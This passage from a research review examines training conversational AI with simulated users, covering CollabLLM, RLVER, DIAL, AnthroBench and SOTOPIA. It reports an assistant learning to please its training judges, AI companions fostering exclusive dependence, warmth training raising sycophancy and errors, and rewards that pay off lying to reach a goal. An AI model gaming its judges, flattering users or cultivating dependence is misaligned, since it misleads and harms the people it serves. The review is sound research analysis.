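But a good score with a held-out simulator can still exaggerate the benefit to people. The assistant trained with basic role-play scored about 12 points higher than the original assistant with both fine-tuned simulators, yet human participants had no preference between the two assistants. One likely reason is that the judges scoring the simulated conversations had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that those judges score highly. On WildBench, which used different judges, its gain was only 2.5 percentage points. WildBench also used different tasks, so the change of judges may not explain the whole drop.

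Differences between assistants can also grow over a conversation. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, scores fell in later turns, and they fell more steeply for an assistant trained with role-play and real openings than for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When a role-play simulator played the user, scores stayed about level, apparently because its orderly follow-up messages made the fifth turn no harder than the second. In the human study, the lead of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow, although the results for individual turns are less certain.

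### Training on real conversations without a simulator

Developers can avoid simulated users by training on recorded conversations. The assistant sees a real conversation up to some point and writes the next reply, which the judges score.

When Suh and colleagues tried this, the resulting assistant met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, almost the same as the 61.5% achieved with the fine-tuned simulator. It beat all three assistants trained with role-play, winning 57.3% to 63.0% of direct comparisons, so training with an unrealistic simulated user can be worse than training without one.

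This method has an advantage on WildBench, where the assistant also writes one reply to a recorded conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with every partner, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The assistant trained on recorded conversations was not tested with people. Much of the fine-tuned simulator's benefit may therefore come from real users' messages, and a smaller part from practice in whole conversations.

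The two methods can be combined by starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. This gives the simulator's mistakes less time to build up. But it also prevents the assistant from learning strategies whose benefits come later, such as asking several questions before writing anything. Suh and colleagues propose this combination as future work, along with collecting new conversations as the assistant changes and retraining the simulator on them.

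### CollabLLM: rewarding a reply for what follows

CollabLLM gives a more favorable picture of role-play simulators. Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. A reply's score is the average of R* over simulated continuations of the conversation, where

R* = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating.

Length is the number of tokens, λ sets how much each token costs, and the judge rates engagement from 0 to 1.

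One of their examples is a request for a program that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code, but the code also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Reply B has questions about how the user wants the text split and how to handle errors. A judge who sees only these replies prefers A because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero if only the code is graded, because A's code is wrong and B contains none.

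The order changes when the simulated user answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A leads to correct code in one of three continuations and B in two of three. Let the average length penalties be 0.3 and 0.2, and the engagement ratings 0.4 and 0.8:

A: 0.33 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.43

B: 0.67 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.27

Training then favors the question. In the researchers' own comparison, B's advantage was also much larger when they looked two or three turns ahead. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and the amount of simulation required.

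The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM that did best overall. All these tests used a simulated user.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the target article (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct math answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
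| Interactivity in document writing, rated by a judge | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The rise in interactivity is the least surprising result, since the reward included a rating for it. The improvements in code and math are stronger evidence that the questions were useful, because the model couldn't have improved there just by seeming engaged.

The increase in clarifying questions also carried over to a different kind of task. After training on programming help, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions about a text, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it also asked more often when the question was already clear, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

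### What people thought of CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Participants wrote blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements, as in the later study by Suh and colleagues. Each participant worked with just one of the three assistants for at least eight turns, and gave ratings from 1 to 10 during and after the conversation.

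With CollabLLM, 56.9% of participants gave their finished document a top rating of 9 to 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. That figure matches the percentage-point difference between the two shares, so it doesn't mean average ratings rose by 17.6%.

The averages were much closer. In Microsoft's summary of the study, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM beat the better of the two other assistants by 0.12 points on document quality and 0.14 points on the interaction. With roughly 67 people per assistant, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

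People finished about two minutes (10.4%) sooner with CollabLLM than with the original model. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so part of the difference may come from shorter replies. From the sixth turn to the ninth, ratings for the original model dropped while CollabLLM's rose. One participant complained that the original model agreed with almost everything. Another said CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

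### Why role-play may have worked better for CollabLLM

Suh and colleagues took their basic role-play prompt and their judges' scoring guide from CollabLLM, so the wording of the role-play instructions doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

The reward is a more likely explanation. CollabLLM's reward included measures that didn't depend on the simulated user's approval, such as whether code passed its tests or how closely a document matched a real article, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judges' opinions. CollabLLM also scored each reply using only the next few turns, which limited the effect of unrealistic user messages.

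CollabLLM mainly learned to ask questions, and a role-play simulator may be good enough to teach this. The simulator is instructed to leave out details at first, so an assistant that asks for them does better. Real users leave out details too, even if they phrase their messages differently. The same simulator could be much less useful for teaching an assistant how to respond when someone gets annoyed or gives up.

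The way people gave their opinions may also matter. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues chose between two replies immediately, before a clarifying question could prove useful. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, whichever assistant had written it. Participants in the CollabLLM study stayed with one assistant and could judge the finished document. The CollabLLM method is better for measuring delayed benefits, while comparing replies side by side makes small differences between them easier to detect.

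The studies also differed in other ways, including the size of the assistant and the model playing the user, and no experiment has tested these differences separately. The human results may also be closer than they seem, because CollabLLM's lead in average ratings was small and Suh and colleagues' results don't rule out a small benefit from role-play training.

CollabLLM shows that a role-play simulator can be useful, but the study didn't compare it with a fine-tuned one. Shirley Wu, CollabLLM's first author, later worked with Khatua on building user simulators. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes how they spent about a month on synthetic user data before deciding to collect real data.

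### A cheap simulator or a strong one

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two role-play simulators of different strength. It trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on conversational tasks such as planning a trip, guessing what the user is thinking of, and changing the user's mind. A language model wrote the user's messages, and fixed rules tracked progress on the task.

Models learned faster and did better when trained with GPT-4o as the user than with the open model Qwen3-32B. But models trained with Qwen3-32B also did well when GPT-4o played the user, so the researchers recommend Qwen3-32B as a cheaper option.

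This is a fairly weak test of generalization because both simulated users were assistant models following instructions. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, assistants trained with role-play simulators also did reasonably well with other role-play simulators. Their weakness was much clearer with simulators fine-tuned on real users' messages.

Qian and colleagues also report that their models sometimes did better with real users than with simulated ones, because people offered helpful guidance. In customer service the usual result is the opposite, with simulated users tending to be more helpful than people. The difference may come from the task, since people may enjoy giving hints in a guessing game more than helping an agent process their refund. A higher score with people doesn't prove that training helped, because an untrained model could benefit from the same hints.

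### Making one simulator less predictable

A simulated partner that always reacts in the same way gives the trained model little reason to learn more than one approach. The simplest way to vary its reactions is to raise its temperature. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

p^(1/T).

Suppose a simulated customer is about to say "yes" with a probability of 60% or "no" with a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "yes" becomes

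0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 98.3%.

The model being trained would then almost never face a refusal.

*LOGIGEN* tested its customer-service agents throughout training with two simulated customers, DeepSeek-V3.2, which was used in training, and GPT-4.1, which was not. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the agent trained at a temperature of 0.1 improved on retail tasks for the first 600 to 700 steps and then got much worse. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its results stayed high throughout, so testing only with that customer would have hidden the decline.

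The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually outperformed the other agent. No people took part, so the experiment shows better transfer to another language model but doesn't show whether the gains carry over to customers.

### Simulator collapse

Raising the temperature has limited effect if the simulator assigns certain reactions very low probability. At a temperature of 1, a reply with a probability of one in a thousand turns up about once in a thousand tries. Language models tuned as assistants often give mostly a few typical answers, a problem called mode collapse.

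In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) call the result of training with such a partner "simulator collapse". The partner keeps giving its most typical reaction, and the model settles on a narrow strategy that exploits that reaction. The strategy then works poorly with other simulators and with real users. The researchers tested two remedies.

Verbalized sampling changes how the simulator chooses its next message. Instead of writing one message, it lists several possible ones with a probability for each, and the program draws one at random. For example, a simulated person who receives a request for a donation might produce this invented list:

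| Possible reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Asks what the charity does with the money | 0.35 |
| Agrees to give a small amount | 0.30 |
| Can't afford it at the moment | 0.20 |
| Changes the subject | 0.15 |

If prompted for a single message, the simulator might have asked about the charity nearly every time. With a list of possible messages, the model also has to learn what to do when someone can't afford to give. The method needs no further training of the simulator, but the probabilities are the simulator's own guesses, so they could still be wrong about how often real people change the subject, for example.

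The other remedy, co-training, replaces the single fixed simulator with a group of simulators that also learn during training. The model has to cope with all of them as they change.

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues tested the remedies on requests for charitable donations, on customer service in τ²-bench, and on CooperBench. Compared with training against one simulator, verbalized sampling improved success with held-out simulators by up to 9%, and co-training by up to 14%. They report a similar gain with real users. The 9% and 14% figures are the largest improvements, so the typical benefit may be smaller. In the donation task, success means that the model persuaded someone, whether or not it did so fairly.

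### The lesson from Overcooked

Earlier research on the cooperative video game *Overcooked* suggests that variety alone may not be enough. In the game, two players share a kitchen and have to prepare and deliver meals without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019).

Artificial players that practice together can develop habits that work only with each other. For example, one player might always wait by the stove because its partner always brings the onions. When a human partner expects help with the onions, that player stands still. Suh and colleagues recount that even players trained in a varied group can develop such conventions and fail to work with people.

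Carroll and colleagues instead trained an artificial player alongside a model that imitated recorded human play. The trained player coordinated well with real people. Suh and colleagues cite this as the basis for their approach, which uses users' messages in place of recorded game moves.

Overcooked is a good test of coordination because each player's success depends on what the other does. People have many more possible moves in conversation, and they don't always share the assistant's goal. A model that imitates human conversation therefore needs far more data and will have more gaps.

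Co-trained simulators could also develop private conventions with the assistant unless something keeps them close to human behavior. Developers could combine the approaches by starting with several simulators fine-tuned on different groups of real users. This would take a lot of compute, but a method from work on games may help. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* describes a way to train larger groups of partners by sharing some parameters among them.

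### A practical sequence of tests

Developers can run the cheaper tests first and use people to check the results that survive them.

1. **Test with several held-out simulators.** At least one should have learned from real users' messages, since role-play simulators share many habits. Using several also matters because Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests during training, as in LOGIGEN, can reveal when further practice starts to do harm.
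2. **Use judges that played no part in training.** Otherwise, an assistant that has learned the judges' tastes can score well even with an unfamiliar partner. Where a task has a checkable result, such as working code or a correct booking, developers should report it separately.
3. **Compare scores turn by turn.** An average over the whole conversation can hide a decline near the end. Developers should also count how many conversations reach each turn, because the scores may look better if dissatisfied users leave early.
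4. **Run a smaller study with people.** It should include the original assistant as well as the trained one, and if possible an assistant trained on recorded conversations without a simulator. Side-by-side choices are useful for comparing replies, but some participants should stay with one assistant to the end, so that slow benefits and accumulating irritation have time to appear.

The study can't be too small, because the differences between assistants are often modest. If two assistants are about equally popular and every choice is independent, the 95% margin of error for a win rate is approximately

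1.96 × √(0.25 / n),

where n is the number of choices. Thirty people making five choices each would give 150 choices and a margin of 8 percentage points. A win rate of 58%, like the one for the fine-tuned simulator, would barely stand out from 50%. With 600 choices, the margin falls to 4 points. In practice, one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people to keep choosing.

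## Can simulated partners teach relational norms?

Simulated partners can help a model predict how people will react to what it says, but they can't determine how the model should treat people, so developers have to supply that standard. Simulated partners can then help the model practice meeting the standard and show where it fails. The evidence comes from studies of emotional support, mental-health chat, companionship and general advice. People took part in several of these studies, but none tested whether training with simulated partners made a model a better friend, tutor or counselor to real people over time.

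### Predicting a reaction and setting a standard

Suppose Marta has moved to a new city and chats with an AI companion every evening. Her sister invites her to dinner on Saturday, and Marta tells the companion she would rather stay in and talk to it. The companion could say it would love that, because nobody else understands her the way it does. Or it could encourage her to go and offer to hear about the dinner afterwards.

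Now suppose a perfect simulator predicts both results. The first reply gives Marta 9 points of pleasure out of 10 and leaves a 20% chance that she goes to dinner. The second gives her 6 points and a 70% chance. If v is the value of her going, measured in the same points, the replies are worth

first reply: 9 + 0.2v

second reply: 6 + 0.7v.

The second reply is better if v is more than 6. A developer who rewards only Marta's pleasure has set v to 0 and will train the companion to give the first reply. The simulator's predictions are all correct, but they don't determine what v should be.

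The simulator might predict that Marta will be lonelier in six months if she keeps staying in, but someone still has to weigh that against what she wants tonight. Developers could ask what Marta would think in hindsight, as Liang and colleagues did with simulated shoppers. But her later opinion is another reaction, and a person who has come to depend on a companion may well approve of the replies that made them dependent.

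Some norms also don't depend on the outcome. The companion has no grounds for claiming that nobody else understands Marta, so a norm of candor rules out the first reply even if it does her no harm. Other norms, such as a rule against deepening dependence, are hard to follow without predicting how a reply will affect her.

The first reply resembles what some real users describe. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people said their AI companions claimed to need them, made their love conditional on how much the user invested in the relationship, and sometimes presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood the user. When one woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how much it meant to her.

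*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) offers part of a standard for such cases. It defines emotional reliance as how much someone turns to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that grows more intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. By these definitions, Marta's evening chats needn't be a problem, but a reply that sets the companion above her sister encourages exclusive reliance.

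### Rewarding a model for making the user feel better

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a simulated user's reaction as the whole reward for the conversation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to give emotional support, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the user:

1. The simulated user receives a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting comfort or advice.
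2. After each reply from the trained model, DeepSeek-V3 works out how the character would feel about it, writes down the character's thoughts and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100.
3. It writes the character's next message to fit the new score.
4. The conversation ends when the character's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

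The researchers call these rewards "verifiable" because each score follows from reasoning that anyone can read. The word usually has the stronger meaning that a program can compare an answer with the correct one, as in mathematics. There is no correct emotion score to compare with DeepSeek's.

The table shows results for the best trained model, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
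|---|---|---|---|
| Average emotion score, emotional support | 13.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| Support conversations that reached the top score | 2% | 42% | 55% |
| Support conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% | 4% |
| Average emotion score, everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 | 83.3 |

The small model nearly matched Gemini at emotional support but remained 21 points behind in everyday chat, which its training didn't include. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the users in the tests, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

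No people talked to the trained model in these tests. The researchers cite earlier work in which the emotion score correlated strongly with an established questionnaire on helping relationships and with ratings of empathy. That makes the score a reasonable starting point, but a measure can become less accurate once a model trains on it, as GPT-4's scores did in SOTOPIA-π.

The set-up also contains a narrow standard of conduct. The instructions tell the model that it is chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. In one published case, the user's hidden need was sincere praise. During training, the model used more praise and "deep empathy," while advice stayed rare. The researchers' category of deep empathy includes expressing views similar to the user's and telling stories from the supporter's own life, which a language model would have to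 make up.

The training did teach some judgment. Advice lowered the emotion score at first, but the best model learned to give it in ways that raised the score. Waiting for the right moment to give advice is one way a friend shows care. But the reward would favor telling Marta something she didn't want to hear only if the simulated Marta appreciated it.

Training with a simulated user who was harder to please produced a worse model. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a more reserved user that accepted 33.1% of the model's attempts at support, compared with 52.4% for the standard user. The model trained with the reserved user scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 for the model trained with the standard user. On a test with reserved users, the scores were 44.7 and 59.6. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Developers might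 do better to start with receptive users and introduce reserved ones later, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Warmth can make a model less accurate

A model trained to comfort people may also become less likely to correct them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported this effect in five models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They published the final results in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

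The study used real conversations rather than simulated partners. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from these conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some questions had an added sentence about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief.

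| User's message | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 percentage points |
| Question with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so these are large increases. Training on replies rewritten in a cold style had little effect on accuracy or improved it, which suggests that the warm style caused the increases. The test used single messages with factual questions, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in a long conversation with a friend or counselor.

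Wang, Ma and colleagues checked that their RLVER model kept its skills in math, programming and following instructions, but the result for the warm models suggests that these checks could miss a side effect. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of math and general knowledge, apart from one small model on one test, yet they gave more wrong answers elsewhere. To find out whether RLVER has the same side effect, researchers would have to test how its model responds when a sad user says something false.

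Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. A model could also practice such disagreement with simulated users. For example, the user could be upset and also mistaken about a medicine, and a judge with the correct answer could check whether the model comforted the user without confirming the mistake.

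### Learning from simulated peers

Approval from people outside the conversation can also shape behavior. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) arranged groups of 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid to discuss 9,662 controversial or risky questions. One agent answered a question, its neighbors rated the answer and explained their ratings, and the agent then revised its answer. Agents remembered their earlier answers, which helped them stay consistent. ChatGPT also rated the answers as an observer.

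The researchers used these discussions to train a small model, Alpaca, that hadn't taken part. It learned to prefer highly rated answers, to criticize answers, and to revise bad ones. For the first and third skills, it compared several answers to the same question. Each answer i that wasn't the best received the penalty

max(L_best − L_i + (r_best − r_i) × M, 0),

where r is an answer's rating, L is lower when the model finds the answer more likely, and M controls how much the ratings matter. Suppose the best answer has a rating of 7 and another has 4, with M = 0.1. If L is 1.0 for the best answer and 1.2 for the other, the penalty is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.1. It disappears once the gap in L reaches 0.3. The model therefore learns to separate a good answer from a terrible one more sharply than from a mediocre one.

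People rated the results on a scale from 1 to 10. On ordinary test questions, Alpaca's average rose from 5.49 to 7.35. On a version of the test designed to provoke bad answers, it rose from 2.52 to 8.23. Training on the best answers alone raised the second score only to 3.49, so most of that gain came from adding the comparisons, criticism and revisions.

This is good evidence that simulated discussion can improve single answers. It is weaker evidence about relational norms, because the agents discussed how to answer a question regardless of who asked it. Nobody had made a promise, asked for a favor or told anyone a secret. A simulated society that judges whether an answer is generally acceptable may approve of the same blunt criticism from a tutor and from a customer-service agent.

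### Letting clients react and experts judge

Another approach uses simulated people to draw out realistic behavior and a separate standard to judge it. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built simulated clients for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. They trained the clients, not the chatbot, to reveal the mistakes Ash makes with real people.

They started by fine-tuning a large Llama model on up to 160,000 real sessions. A second model, the discriminator, then learned to tell real clients from simulated ones. Each simulated message earned a reward based on how much it changed the discriminator's estimate p that the client was real:

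reward = log(p after / (1 − p after)) − log(p before / (1 − p before))

If a message raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39. For the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator wrote eight alternatives, and the researchers trained it to prefer the most realistic one over the least realistic. They repeated this three times, with a new discriminator each time.

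The researchers checked the simulated clients by comparing real and simulated conversations with 14 versions of the chatbot. GPT-5 looked for more than 35 kinds of problem, including unclear wording, invented facts and replies that dismissed the client's feelings. It found problems in 3.02% of the chatbot's messages to real clients. The rate was 0.98% to 2.54% when ordinary assistant models, which were too compliant, played the client. It was 3.07% to 3.31% with the fine-tuned clients.

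With additional training, the simulated client better predicted which versions of the chatbot would have more problems. The correlation between simulated and real problem rates was 0.48 with GPT-4o as the client, 0.53 after fine-tuning, and 0.82 after two rounds of training against the discriminator, then fell slightly to 0.78 after a third.

Long conversations remained a weakness. Even with the improved clients, the discriminator was right about 53% of the time after one turn but at least 87% of the time after 25. The researchers measured realism automatically and didn't ask people to judge it.

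In DIAL, the simulated client predicts what a real client might say, and a separate list of problems defines what counts as bad support. With a different list, the same client could serve a different purpose. Zhu and colleagues warn that realistic simulators could help someone train a chatbot to maximize engagement at the expense of users' wellbeing. They did not use these clients to train the support chatbot, leaving that to future work.

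### Measuring how a model builds a relationship

Researchers can also use simulated users to measure how often a model acts as though it had a relationship with the user. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes AnthroBench, which measures 14 humanlike behaviors, such as expressing empathy, claiming to have emotions and mentioning a body. Gemini 1.5 Pro played users who wanted friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning. Each of the four models tested had 960 conversations of five turns, and three judges labeled the replies.

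All four behaved similarly. They often validated the user's feelings or built rapport, especially in friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so testing only single replies would have missed many of them.

The researchers then had 1,101 people chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini, one instructed to show many of the behaviors and the other to show few. People rated the first version's human-likeness at 4.0 out of 5 and the second's at 3.25. They also used more human terms for the first when writing about it afterwards.

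The human study therefore supports the link between the behaviors AnthroBench counts and how human a chatbot seems. It can't show which behavior mattered most, because the two versions differed in all the main categories. It also didn't test whether people became attached to the chatbot or whether such attachment was good for them. The researchers point out that some of these behaviors may be harmless or helpful in one setting and risky in another, so a high score isn't necessarily bad.

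OpenAI tests its models for emotional reliance by using a language model to check whether their replies break company policies on unhealthy dependence. This has been one of its standard safety tests since GPT-5.1. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its desired behavior by 65% to 80%.

The test conversations represent difficult cases from real use, and the grader scores the model's replies to them. This seems to differ from using a simulated user who reacts and comes back the next day. The score also reflects only whether a reply avoids forbidden content. A cold reply could pass, so the test sets a minimum standard and doesn't show whether the model is caring.

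The people most at risk are also rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, The Decoder reported. With 800 million users, that would be about 1.2 million people, but a random sample of 1,000 simulated users would include only one or two. Developers would need to add such users deliberately, especially since Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to treat a small vulnerable group differently from everyone else.

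### Trust, conflict and repair

Many relational norms concern what happens after someone has been let down. A simulated partner can teach these only if its behavior changes with the history of the relationship. Several projects from 2026 try to build such partners.

*CompanionBench* (2026) uses a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, with a hidden "disclosure gate" that lets the simulated user reveal more about itself only when the companion has earned its trust. The benchmark scores warmth separately from the substance of the support, in both Chinese and English. Models built to play characters ranked near the bottom, even though they immersed the user most. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds a penalty for hurting the user. After a rupture (a break in trust), the simulated user becomes more guarded.

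This makes tact matter beyond the current reply, because an offended user will tell the model less. But the rule for when people open up is still an assumption. Rewarding disclosure could also backfire, since a person may reveal more out of trust in the companion or because they have nobody else to tell.

Therapy has more detailed guidance on repair. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026), a simulated client privately assesses each of the counselor's turns. If the client withdraws or becomes confrontational, a planner guides the counselor through the stages of repair. If the client objects to an exercise, the counselor might slow down, offer a choice or suggest something else. If they disagree about what to work on, they must settle that first, and the client's priority takes precedence. These rules come from clinical theory, so the standard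 is explicit.

A fixed set of rules may still be too simple. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) compared clinicians with three language models. Given definitions of the signs of rupture, the models matched the reference labels for every main type. Clinicians agreed with each other less, partly because they looked for tensions across the whole conversation and accepted that some signs were ambiguous. The models' high score may therefore show only that they applied the definitions consistently, not that they understood the clients better.

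Repair was harder to define because clinicians drew on their history with the person and their sense of the moment, and no strategy suited every rupture of a given type. A model rewarded for following the stages would get useful practice, but it might also learn to offer a choice when the client just wanted an apology. Judges could allow for this by accepting several good repairs and checking how the client responds over the next few sessions.

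### Does SOTOPIA reward getting one's way?

Critics can object that SOTOPIA teaches the wrong lesson because its characters succeed by achieving private goals, even if they mislead someone. Its seven scores include relationships and social rules, but SOTOPIA-RL left social rules out of its reward. SOTOPIA itself takes an unweighted average of the scores, so a character can make up for bad conduct by getting what they want.

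One rule in LIFELONG-SOTOPIA discourages a form of openness. Goel and Zhu take points off a character's believability for repeating its exact goal, because the goal is private information. They reasonably wanted to stop models from reciting their instructions, but a judge who applied the rule strictly might also penalize a character for telling a friend what it wanted and why.

Defenders can reply that the problem lies in the reward and not in the environment. Many scenes call for cooperation or accommodation, and a developer can change how the scores combine. For example, the reward could be

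reward = goal score × h,

where h is 0 if the character lied and 1 otherwise. Suppose Ana gets Ben's car by inventing a medical emergency. Her goal score of 9 now earns her nothing, while an honest request that gets her a lift, with a goal score of 4, earns 4.

Simulation has an advantage here because the program stores facts that the other character can't see. A judge can check Ana's story against her profile, even if Ben never finds out that she lied. This check works best for plain falsehoods. It is harder to tell whether Ana misled Ben by leaving something out, and the filters that Williams and colleagues tested often missed subtle manipulation.

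The objection is therefore a good reason not to train on SOTOPIA's goal score or plain average, but it isn't a good reason to avoid its scenes. To teach promise-keeping, a developer would still need scenes in which keeping a promise leaves the character worse off, and would need to reward the model for keeping it anyway.

### Can a simulator teach norms its model doesn't have?

A simulated partner built from a language model may only reflect the norms the model already has. If the model does not treat flattering a lonely person as wrong, the friends it simulates may not object either, and a judge built from the same model could miss the problem too.

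One reply is that a model may know a norm without applying it. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model play everyone an answer might affect, so that it could consider the consequences before answering. They then trained the model on its output. In 875 ratings, users judged their 13-billion-parameter model to be better aligned with human values than GPT-4. Practice can evidently draw out knowledge that a model doesn't normally use. But Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes and the model's interpretation of human values may be inaccurate, which could introduce bias.

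A small model can also learn from a better one. Alpaca improved after training on discussions among larger models, including GPT-4. This answers the objection for Alpaca, but not for the system as a whole, because it doesn't explain where the larger models got their norms.

Messages from real people give a model information it lacked, as DIAL's resistant clients show, but they mainly improve its predictions. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) points out that even a model that matched a society's views perfectly might not match its moral aspirations. For example, people may often flatter their friends and still think a good friend should be honest.

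The objection is right that simulation can't be the only source of norms. Clinicians, teachers and users can supply standards that the model doesn't hold, and simulated partners can provide situations to practice them in. The model still has to understand a standard well enough to apply it, so people need to check the judge's decisions, particularly where the model and the experts disagree.

### Can one simulator represent different cultures and roles?

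Liu and colleagues warn that a society of publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream values. Their study also kept norms fixed and used only English. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues note that norms about empathy and emotional expression differ between cultures, but their test used English and one type of simulated user.

Developers can respond by fine-tuning simulators on messages from different communities. *CompanionBench*'s tests in Chinese and English are a start, though two languages can't represent every culture where they are spoken. Telling one model to play people from many countries is easier, but it may exaggerate the differences between them, as it did in Smith's survey research.

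The model's role needs to be varied separately from the user's situation. RLVER always casts the model as a friend, whether the user is upset about a quarrel or worried about exams. Researchers could instead keep Marta's message the same and change only the role. A friend might ask why she doesn't want to see her sister, a therapist might explore whether she has been avoiding people, and a language tutor might say something kind and return to the lesson. A judge that prefers the same reply in all three cases isn't taking the role into account.

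More simulators would improve the predictions but would not settle whose norms should apply. Turning down a sister's invitation is a serious slight in some families and needs no excuse in others. A good simulator could predict how upset Marta's sister would be, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight the companion should give the family's expectations when Marta wants to stay home.
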